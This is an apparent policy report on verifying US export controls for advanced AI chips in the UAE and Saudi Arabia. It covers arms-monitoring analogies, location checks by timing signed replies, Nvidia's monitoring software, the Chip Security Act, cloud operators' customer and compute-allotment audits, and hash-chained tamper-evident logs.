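The staffing for arms monitoring is harder to copy. Every embassy military office must name an American government employee as its contact for monitoring. The United States already has these offices in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, while BIS has no officer in Saudi Arabia. Military staff who carry out some Blue Lantern visits for the State Department could, in principle, read serial numbers in a data center for the Commerce Department, but they would need technical training to do more.

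The threat of ending supply is strong in law but weaker in practice. Under the Arms Export Control Act, if the President or Congress finds that a country has substantially violated its agreement, the country loses further sales and deliveries until the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not recur. The State Department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO examined 12 incidents in detail and found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the investigations were under way. The threat has occasionally had an effect. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

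Blue Lantern has a milder sanction that officials use more readily. If a buyer refuses a check, the State Department can deny the pending licence or remove the buyer from it. This works because the buyer needs a licence for the next shipment. It would work on Humain, but not automatically on G42, which can currently buy chips without a licence.

A threat to end supply might worry a chip buyer more than an arms buyer, because AI chips lose much of their commercial value when a faster generation arrives, while a missile can stay useful for years in storage. But the threat depends on the US government's willingness to lose the sale, and it has invested a great deal of prestige in its Gulf chip deals.

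### Where the analogy fails

The main difference between arms and chips is how people discover misuse. A fired missile leaves wreckage, and an armoured vehicle in a militia's hands can appear on television. DSCA or the State Department learned of 12 of the 158 incidents in DSCA's tracker from the news or social media, three times as many as from DSCA's own assessment visits. In another case, the State Department confirmed that a country had flown American fighter jets from bases the United States had not approved.

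A chip can serve a forbidden user without leaving its authorised rack. Suppose an operator in Abu Dhabi rents a thousand GPUs to a Malaysian company that is secretly buying computing time for a Chinese laboratory. An inspector with the full Golden Sentry checklist would find every serial number in place, every seal intact and the hall locked. The chips would run just as hot as they would for a legitimate customer, and a journalist filming from outside the fence would see nothing unusual.

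The arms programmes do little to detect misuse by an authorised holder. In 2022 GAO found that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to identify weapons that buyers used for unauthorised purposes. In September 2024 the department was still studying the problem with the State Department. Reporters, intelligence agencies and victims reveal some of the misuse that the monitoring misses. For chips, the best substitute for these sources is a record of who used the chips and for what, which the operator usually keeps.

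The approach used for arms is even less useful for model weights. The *End-use monitoring* section of the Code of Federal Regulations puts both hardware and technical data, such as design drawings, within Blue Lantern's scope. But an inventory of drawings, like a count of weight files, cannot show whether anyone has made a copy.

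## Proving where a chip is

An inspector who counts servers once a year learns where they were on one day. Location verification, which covers any method of confirming from a distance where a chip is, could fill in the rest of the year. A chip's location reveals almost nothing about where its users are, because they can log in from anywhere. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing or who owns it. G42, for example, could sell a server to another company without moving it.

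### Papers, cameras and returned chips

The cheapest method is to check the shipping records. For a sample of exported chips, an auditor compares the licence and invoice with the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. If the invoice lists 40 servers and the warehouse signed for 38, the auditor asks about the other two. Avellar and Grunewald think this works mainly for direct sales by American companies, because chips sold through distributors can pass through many small resellers around the world. Anyone in that chain can also forge a document. But the records cover chips in transit, which the more technical methods mostly miss.

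An auditor can also inspect the servers by video, through fixed cameras or by directing an employee who carries one. International nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. The main danger now is faked video, which AI can generate convincingly in real time. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each camera sign its footage with its own key and be placed in view of another camera. The auditor would also make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code.

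These precautions help show that the picture is real, but the auditor would still have to watch for replica servers. Suitable cameras may also be hard to find. The kind that nuclear inspectors use is not on general sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial model they found records its own location.

A third method is to have owners send in chips for inspection. BIS would choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine and return it. No inspector would have to enter the data center. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centers replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

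At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace about 158 a year. Recalling 29 random chips every quarter would add 116 a year. If a tenth of the chips were missing, each recall would have a 95% chance of revealing it. The recalls would be a large increase in work for the repair staff, although they would affect only about one chip in 300 each year. The deadline matters more, because southern China is less than a day's flight from the Gulf. A smuggler with 48 hours' notice might get a chip back in time, but 24 hours would make that much harder. The owner would also have to accept chips that American officials had handled out of its sight, which a state-backed Emirati company might refuse. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

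### Timing a signed reply

Satellite navigation seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before and starts a clock.
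2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is simple:

greatest distance = signal speed × elapsed time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server's message after one millisecond, it is within about 100 km of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back.

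Suppose the landmark server is in Abu Dhabi and the chip is supposed to be on a campus 20 km away. The message takes 0.2 milliseconds to make the round trip. If network equipment and the signing take another 2 milliseconds, the server receives the reply after 2.2 milliseconds, which shows that the chip is within 220 km.

Now suppose that the chip is really in southern China, about 6,000 km away. The round trip is 12,000 km, which takes 60 milliseconds before any processing by the chip. The reply arrives after 62 milliseconds, which shows that the chip is within 6,200 km of the server. That area includes both southern China and Abu Dhabi, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in either place.

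A congested network could also cause a slow reply. The server can therefore send a hundred requests and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. If the fastest reply still takes 62 milliseconds, the operator needs to explain the delay.

The test also detects a dummy server that forwards the question to a genuine chip in China, because the 60 milliseconds of travel add to the measured response time.

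The limits of the method depend on where the chip might have gone:

| Where the chip is | Distance from a server in Abu Dhabi | Fastest reply through fibre | Fastest reply at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus near Abu Dhabi | 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.13 ms |
| Bandar Abbas, Iran | About 350 km | 3.5 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Western edge of China | About 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Southern China | About 6,000 km | 60 ms | 40 ms |

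A server in the Gulf can easily confirm that a chip is not in China, because even a 10-millisecond limit on the chip's reply would exclude the whole country. Iran is much harder to rule out, because a chip in Bandar Abbas could comfortably meet that limit. Excluding it would take a limit of about 2 milliseconds, which leaves little room for slow equipment. The difficulty matters because traders in the UAE have sent many controlled goods to Iran. No practical limit would distinguish G42's building from an unapproved company's building in the same city.

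### How the timing can fail

The calculation assumes that the key has never left the chip, that the server is honest and that the chip is running, any of which could be false.

Someone who controls the network can slow the replies by sending them on a detour. This cannot make a distant chip look close, but if all of an operator's chips reply slowly, the server cannot distinguish the smuggled ones from the rest. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that unusually fast private lines could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. That is a serious problem between neighbouring countries, but it matters less over 6,000 km, where no line can cut the delay below 40 milliseconds.

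A compromised landmark server is worse, since whoever controls its clock can make it report any time they choose. A server in a commercial building in Abu Dhabi is within reach of the state that controls G42. One in Bahrain, about 425 km away, would be harder for the UAE to tamper with and could still rule out China, though not Iran. A server inside the US embassy in Abu Dhabi might be hard to tamper with and also rule out both countries. Using several servers under separate control would also help, because a false time from one would conflict with the times from the others.

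To counter evasion, Avellar and Grunewald propose dense networks of servers near high-risk countries and a central registry of each chip's declared location. The registry would also help with chips that cannot reply because they are in a crate or switched off. If a server left the factory in March and none of its chips had replied by June, BIS would have a reason to call the buyer. BIS would need a rule on how long chips can go without replying, since repairs and slow installations also keep them offline.

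| Method | Main weakness | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Forged papers and long chains of resellers | Low |
| Remote video | Staged or synthetic scenes | Medium |
| Random return requests | Replicas, and time to fetch a chip from abroad | High |
| Measuring the delay | Chips that are in transit or switched off | High |

They recommend running delay measurements all the time, using video to check anything odd, and saving visits by officials for the most serious cases.

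### The prototype and its cost

Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The demonstration used ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud, Transformer reports, so a full network might not need much new equipment. The test did not involve an adversary, so it shows that the chips can respond and that a server can time the responses, but not how well the system would withstand a determined state.

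The published cost estimates are low. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware, the built-in software that would let the chips answer, at less than $1 million. They put the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each. All these figures come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that published their report and whose researchers promote the method.

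The figures also leave out the people who would follow up on failed checks. If one chip in a thousand stopped responding each week for innocent reasons, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 cases a week, which could occupy several officials full time.

### Nvidia's software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring GPUs. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that one feature could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reported that Nvidia stressed the service contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switch or backdoor.

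The service is now called Fleet Intelligence and is free. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. The program only reads from the machine and cannot change its settings. Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can see what it collects. Once a day, or on request, each GPU also signs a description of its own configuration, and a separate Nvidia service checks the signature.

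The signed check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the chip the researchers used for their prototype. This limit should not affect G42's and Humain's first approvals, which are for Blackwell-class hardware, but an operator with H100s could use the service only to monitor them.

Nvidia's technical description explains the signed check in some detail but not how the service determines location. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was developing a method based on communication delays with its own servers. If Fleet Intelligence uses that method, its accuracy depends on where those servers are. If the service relies partly on addresses that customers enter, its location data is closer to an operator's own inventory.

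On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Core42 and Humain would probably count, while Microsoft's data centers in the UAE would not. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is probably well under 1% of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. Nvidia also said it would continue its own checks at customer sites after shipment.

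The requirement is commercial, so breaking it would not by itself violate the EAR. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify their products for BIS audits, which suggests that BIS will see the results only when it asks for them. Nvidia could see a problem before BIS does, but telling BIS would mean reporting one of its own customers.

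The company's resellers have reasons to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. He was less happy about the wider compliance burden on honest customers in Southeast Asia.

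### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia made its announcement when Congress was close to requiring some form of checking. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export.

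The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0 according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. In May the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would give BIS enough extra work for 10 employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office also expected BIS to deny more export licences as a result of the law.

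In June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a revised text to the House's annual defence bill. The revision is much looser about how to check a chip. It would accept any of the following:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- regular statements by an American company, or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
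- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that the Secretary finds convincing.

The company's statement is weaker evidence than a chip's signed reply because it rests on the company's word. To make such a statement, an American company must also satisfy the Secretary that it has continuous and secure control of the chips, including repairs and disposal. Microsoft could plausibly do that for its own data centers in the UAE. G42 might also qualify if it became a US company by April 2027, or if the Secretary judged it reliable. Either company would be reporting on chips it controls, and it would have the most to lose if one were missing.

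Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. The rule could require companies, after a reasonable time for repairs, to report to BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary names. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not under such an embargo, so the checks would only have to rule out places such as China and Iran, not confirm that a chip was in the right building.

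The text also says that it does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, physical changes to chips for location checks, or anything that limits what a chip can do. After giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification, the Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly harmed American competitiveness. But the Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, which would be close to the registry Avellar and Grunewald want.

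By November the Senate's version of the defence bill also contained the Chip Security Act, along with two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the provisions in the final bill. The Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

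Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave negotiators the last approval they needed on 3 December. Her anonymous sources said the three bills had changed very little. She describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which sounds closer to Huizenga's June text than to the original bill.

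In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but negotiators had not released the final defence bill and Congress still had to pass it. The House's separate bill had not advanced since its March committee vote, according to wtfvote.us. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, though late changes are common. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove another chip measure from that year's bill. If the Act becomes law before January and keeps the one-year deadline, the final rule will be due by the end of 2027, well after G42's current approval expires.

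### The case for and against

Supporters point to the scale of smuggling and the weakness of existing checks. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by a campaign group, argues that China has repeatedly obtained restricted chips and used them to power its companies' AI models. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, cites the Super Micro charges and says the bill would also protect American industry and jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Senator Elizabeth Warren says "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also called for exploring location checks, as Transformer notes.

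There is a strong case that location checks would help BIS make up for having few officers abroad, since a landmark server can query thousands of chips every day. The case is weaker for smuggling in transit, which the checks would reveal only when chips failed to start up where they should.

The industry first objected that the technology was unproven. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to hold a full review of technical feasibility before legislating. Critics also pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, far longer than the 180 days the original bill allowed.

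This objection is now much weaker. The keys are already in the chips, the prototype worked without new hardware, and Huizenga's text rules out mandatory hardware changes for location checks and allows a year. Nvidia's decision to impose its own software on foreign customers is even harder to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible. But Nvidia has shown only that it can offer such a service to customers who install it, not that the service would catch a customer who wanted to cheat.

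The second objection is that foreign buyers may not trust American hardware that reports to an American company, and might choose Huawei's chips instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. This objection is stronger than the first, because the monitoring software sends Nvidia a detailed picture of how a customer uses its machines. But a timed reply can be just a few bytes that reveal the chip's identity and rough distance, and a government could require it without the rest of Fleet Intelligence. Huawei's chips were also still far behind in quality and volume when Transformer reported on the debate in 2025. For G42, which depends on American approval for its chips, an hourly signed reply seems a small burden.

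### If every chip proved its location

Location checks on G42's chips would cover only those on the register, even if every registered chip replied hourly from the right hall and nobody had tampered with the keys, network or servers. A server that entered the country under another buyer's name would not be on the register, so nobody would expect a reply from it.

The replies would also not show who controlled the chips, who rented them, what the chips were used for, or whether anyone had copied a model's weights. Perfect location checks might even encourage forbidden rentals, because buyers who could no longer smuggle chips out would have more reason to rent them where they were.

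## Audits by cloud operators of who uses the hardware

Renting out a chip changes neither its location nor its serial number, so the evidence of who uses it is in the records of the company that runs the data center. BIS gives American companies easier terms than others. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other approved US companies can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirements BIS introduced in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil do not apply to recipients with an American headquarters or parent, if the supplier reports the transaction. Whether BIS is right to trust American companies more depends on how much an operator can find out about its customers.

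### Owner, operator, end user and end use

A company that buys a machine for its own office is its owner, operator and end user, but in a cloud data center these can be three different parties. The owner has legal title to the chip, the operator runs it day to day, and the end user is the person or company whose work runs on it. The end use is that work.

Suppose an American cloud company owns and operates a data hall in Abu Dhabi. It rents the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Dubai firm that trains software to read X-rays. A company in Shenzhen then buys the Dubai firm. The same engineers keep logging in and the servers stay in their racks, so neither an inspector reading serial numbers nor a landmark server would detect the change of ownership.

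But the company renting the chips now has a Chinese parent. The rental is about 15.8 million units on BIS's measure, above the 12 million threshold, so the American company presumably needs a licence to keep serving the firm. The end use might not change until August, when the new owner hands the accounts to its own researchers to train a different model. Someone who checked the Dubai company register would see the sale, but possibly nobody outside the firm would notice the new project.

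### What an American operator can see

The operator knows its tenants mainly through contracts, payments and the machines they use. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) advises operators to log who used the infrastructure, when and from where, because investigators may later need the information. Each kind of record has a gap:

| Record | What the operator learns | What can stay hidden |
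|---|---|---|
| Contract and company papers | The tenant's name, address and declared owners | Who is really behind a front company |
| Payments | Which account paid | Who reimbursed the payer |
| Allotment logs | Which GPUs the tenant had, and for how long | What the GPUs computed |
| Sign-in records | The account, the time and the network address | Who was at the keyboard |
| Network traffic | How much data moved, and to which address | The content, if the tenant encrypted it |
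| Badge and administrator records | Who entered the hall or changed a setting | What a person with a valid badge did inside |

The last row matters most for the host's staff. An American company that leases its hall may depend on the landlord's technicians for power, cooling and repairs. It can watch them closely if it controls the doors and the administrator accounts. If the landlord runs the badge system, the American company sees only the entries the landlord passes on.

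The operator usually cannot see the content of private work. Tenants encrypt their data, and cloud contracts generally bar the operator from looking at it. Some operators rent out whole machines and run none of their own software on them. Recent Nvidia chips also offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Hospitals and banks trust cloud companies partly because of these protections, so an operator can't simply remove them.

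Usage patterns still give operators some clues. Thousands of GPUs that run together for weeks and constantly exchange data are probably training a large model, but the pattern would look much the same whether the model was meant to write advertisements or plan military operations.

Operators have an even harder time telling whether a tenant is training a model for a restricted company, which the November rule also covers. The operator may know that a tenant used 1,000 GPUs for six weeks and then downloaded a large file. But it has no record of where the tenant sent the file next, so it has to ask.

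Sign-in records can also mislead, because they identify the account but not necessarily the person using it. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) reports that three people, including a serving US soldier, pleaded guilty to a fraud conspiracy after they shared credentials that let overseas IT workers, believed to be North Korean, into American computer networks.

### Checking customers

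Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter "know your customer" checks, mainly for companies that export chips, but a cloud operator could apply them to its tenants. For high-risk customers, the company would collect:

- the registration number, address, parent companies and real owners;
- the names of directors and major shareholders;
- the intended use and the addresses of the facilities;
- a declaration that the customer has no military or weapons purpose.

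The cloud operator would then compare the names with BIS's lists of restricted parties and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists. Commercial software can do much of this and follow chains of ownership through company registers. The main weakness is the data. A firm registered last month in a country with closed records may look clean because nothing about it is public.

Avellar and Grunewald describe the check as a screen before export, not ongoing monitoring. The X-ray firm would have passed when it signed its contract. A cloud operator has an advantage over an exporter because it deals with the customer every day and can cut off the service. It could rerun the search every month and require tenants to report any change of ownership.

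The paper next proposes auditing the checks themselves. Auditors accredited by BIS, or accredited software platforms, would produce a standardized report on each large customer, including any warning signs and how the company resolved them. BIS would then compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers that a company had left out. No such accreditation system exists yet.

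The comparison with shipping records works for chip buyers but would not work for tenants, who receive no shipments. If an operator never filed a report on the X-ray firm, no customs record would reveal the omission. BIS would need another complete list to compare with, such as bank receipts or the allotment logs for every GPU in the hall.

Auditors can also check whether a tenant's declared use fits its line of business. Heavy computing by a small biology laboratory, for example, might raise questions. Avellar and Grunewald would give the task to auditors with local expertise, because business records can be hard to obtain abroad and customers can falsify them. They rate the method low because a determined buyer can acquire a front company whose business explains the computing.

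### Auditing computing allotments

Checks on identity do not show how much computing power each customer had. For that, Avellar and Grunewald propose what they call compute provisioning audits. The cloud company would:

1. gather its allotment logs and billing records for each customer;
2. convert them into a total number of operations;
3. add up each customer's jobs and compare them with the hours billed;
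4. report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

If the company cannot measure how hard the chips worked, it would assume a typical rate or estimate one from power consumption. Assuming 40% of peak for a customer that actually ran its chips at 80% would underestimate the customer's work by half.

The proposed audit measures the work done over a period, while the November rule concerns the computing power that customers can access. A tenant that uses 1,000 H100s for one day does about as much work as one that uses 100 for ten days at the same rate, but only the first has access to more than 12 million units. An audit under the November rule therefore has to look for the largest allotment at any one time, which a six-month total could hide.

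The cloud company performs each of these steps itself. An outside auditor could make the result harder to falsify by accounting for every hour of every chip. A data center with 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. If the customer reports add up to 5 million, and the company attributes 1.4 million to idle time, repairs and its own work, then 800,000 hours are unaccounted for, equal to about 1,100 GPUs running all month. If those GPUs were H100s, that gap alone would be large enough to hide a customer above the threshold.

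A dishonest operator could fill the gap by claiming the hidden customer's work as its own, so the auditor should also ask for evidence of internal work, such as which project it was for and which staff ran it. Power readings would help expose false claims of idle time, because a busy GPU draws far more electricity than an idle one. Malaysia's government may soon hold some of this information. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

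Customers can also divide their work among several companies. A Chinese laboratory that rented 600 H100s from each of three unrelated operators would have 1,800 chips, or about 28 million units, while each operator supplied only about 9.5 million. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud. But BIS applies its threshold to a single data center or to linked ones, so the arrangement might not require a licence. In that case, sharing information would reveal a gap in the rule but no violation.

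### What the law requires

For several years it was unclear whether operators had to check their tenants. A 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not say whether this covered renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips seemed free to rent them, and demand moved to data centers in Southeast Asia.

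Under a policy statement that BIS issued in May 2025, American people and companies may need a licence to provide AI training services if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company based in an arms-embargoed country. This presumably also covers an American engineer who works for an Emirati operator. The requirement depends on what the provider knows and on the purpose of the work, so even a small rental could violate it.

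In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that chips for a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever the company is. It also stated that genuine data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using such chips. The November rule narrowed this allowance, and operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

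BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chips for China, sets the most detailed screening duties. To have its application considered case by case, an exporter of chips such as the H200 must describe to BIS how the recipient screens its customers and list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including companies whose ultimate parents are there. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not transfer weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS approves.

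BIS commits to routinely checking that these statements are accurate, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips' performance before export. It does not require an independent party to check the list of customers, which is more likely to be wrong than the performance claims and much harder for BIS to test.

These duties do not apply to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and they may have had little use even in China. The Chinese government reportedly told companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research (Covington, 2026). In August, Nvidia said its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But BIS could use the January rule as a template when it decides whether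 to renew G42's approval in April 2027.

Congress has not settled whether BIS has the power to control remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act to foreign use of American computing hardware over the internet when that use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it when NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported on Nvidia's warnings to buyers about the bill. In early December, the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

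WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. BIS then issued the November rule without them, so an operator facing a penalty could argue that BIS had no authority over a service that exports nothing. If passed, the Act would remove most of that argument. Meanwhile the rule is in force, and a large American company is unlikely to risk its export privileges to test it.

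### Whether an American operator is enough

An American operator such as Microsoft or Oracle has several advantages, though using one does not eliminate the problem. It can close an account in minutes without asking the host state for permission, and it can keep the most powerful administrator accounts in the United States. Its managers and most of its assets are within reach of American courts. Investigators can subpoena its records and copy its systems, which would be much harder at a company in Abu Dhabi.

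Exporting through a foreign subsidiary does not protect the parent company from penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over illegal exports to a listed Chinese company through its South Korean subsidiary, according to Alvarez & Marsal. A penalty that large would get any board's attention, though Alvarez & Marsal sells compliance advice and has a reason to stress the danger.

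Still, Applied Materials was already subject to these laws when it broke them. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that companies often treat its penalties "as a mere cost of doing business". The maximum civil penalty for each violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so it can exceed what a forbidden deal brings in. But a company that expects to escape detection may still take the risk. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case also allege that senior people at an American company organised the diversion.

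Nvidia's sales policy shows how far a company's standards can differ from the government's. According to NDTV Profit, Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Under that limit, an operator with 35,000 H100s could rent 17,500 of them to Chinese companies, while BIS's threshold is about 760.

Local staff also weaken the operator's control. Guards, technicians and contractors are subject to the host's laws, and some may work for the host. American ownership makes it easier to dismiss one who opens an account for an unauthorised customer, but does not make the act easier to notice. The credential-sharing case involved computer networks in the United States, where American companies had more control over access than they would in the Gulf.

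Cloud operators that notice suspected misuse may hesitate to tell the government. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said the bill would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so, which suggests some are unsure whether they may share what they know about customers.

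The case most relevant to customer checks involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police made on-site checks, and the US Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still under way in November 2026.

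The two suspicions about Megaspeed need different evidence. Investigators can test the claim of diversion by looking for the chips. To judge the rentals, they need to know which companies used the chips, how much capacity each had and what the law allowed at the time. An American operator would probably have handed over its usage records sooner. But the investigation also reached Megaspeed's American supplier, Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. His resignation does not show that Nvidia knew of any violation, but it is a reason not to leave the checking to companies that profit from the customer.

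American ownership is thus good evidence of who controls the chips but much weaker evidence of who uses them. BIS could keep its easier terms for American operators and ask for more in return, such as a monthly account of every GPU-hour and an outside auditor with access to the full customer list. Such an audit would have a good chance of exposing a large hidden tenant if the auditor could trust the logs, but it would not expose a tenant with genuine documents that was secretly working for someone else.

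## Logs and attestation records held by the host

An auditor can account for every GPU-hour only by relying on logs, and in a Gulf data center the host's own staff may write and store them. An access log is a record of who or what used a way into a place or a system, and when. A badge reader at a door produces one, and so does the software that opens customer accounts. An outsider who receives such a log needs to know three things about it:

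- authenticity: who or what wrote the entries;
- integrity: whether anyone altered or deleted entries afterwards;
- completeness: whether the log leaves out anything that happened.

Suppose a log shows that badge 14 entered a hall in Abu Dhabi at 9:00. If an engineer typed the entry by hand to cover for a colleague, the log lacks authenticity. If the badge reader wrote the entry and somebody later changed the badge number, the log lacks integrity. If another person entered through a window at 9:05, the log is incomplete, even if every entry is genuine and unaltered.

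Digital signatures can expose forged log entries. The badge reader signs each entry with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly that text, but not that the badge's owner was carrying the badge. Signing also doesn't stop the host from deleting an entry along with its signature.

### Hash chaining

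Hash chaining is meant to reveal deleted log entries. A hash function turns text of any length into a short number, often called a fingerprint. In a chained log, each entry's fingerprint depends on both the entry itself and the previous fingerprint, so changing or deleting an entry alters every later fingerprint.

In a simplified example, each log entry is a number made up of the time followed by the badge number. The entry's fingerprint is the remainder when that number plus 31 times the previous fingerprint is divided by 997.

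| Entry | As a number | Sum | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00, badge 14 enters | 90,014 | 90,014 + 31 × 0 | 284 |
| 9:40, badge 27 enters | 94,027 | 94,027 + 31 × 284 | 140 |
| 10:15, badge 14 leaves | 101,514 | 101,514 + 31 × 140 | 172 |

Now suppose that badge 27 belongs to a technician who should not have been in the hall, and the host changes the entry to badge 31. Its fingerprint becomes 144, and the last one in the log becomes 296. If the host deletes the entry instead, the last fingerprint becomes 648. (With only 997 possible results, a forger could soon find a false entry that gives the right number. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible results that nobody knows a practical way to do this.)

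However, the host can recalculate the whole chain after changing an entry. An auditor who checks 284, 144 and 296 will find the arithmetic correct, and will detect the change only if they already have the number 172 from somewhere else. The host therefore has to store the latest fingerprint somewhere outside its reach soon after writing the entry. A bank in Abu Dhabi would be a poor choice if the Emirati state is the adversary, while a server in the United States or inside the US embassy would be much better. This one fingerprint protects all the earlier entries because it depends on each of them.

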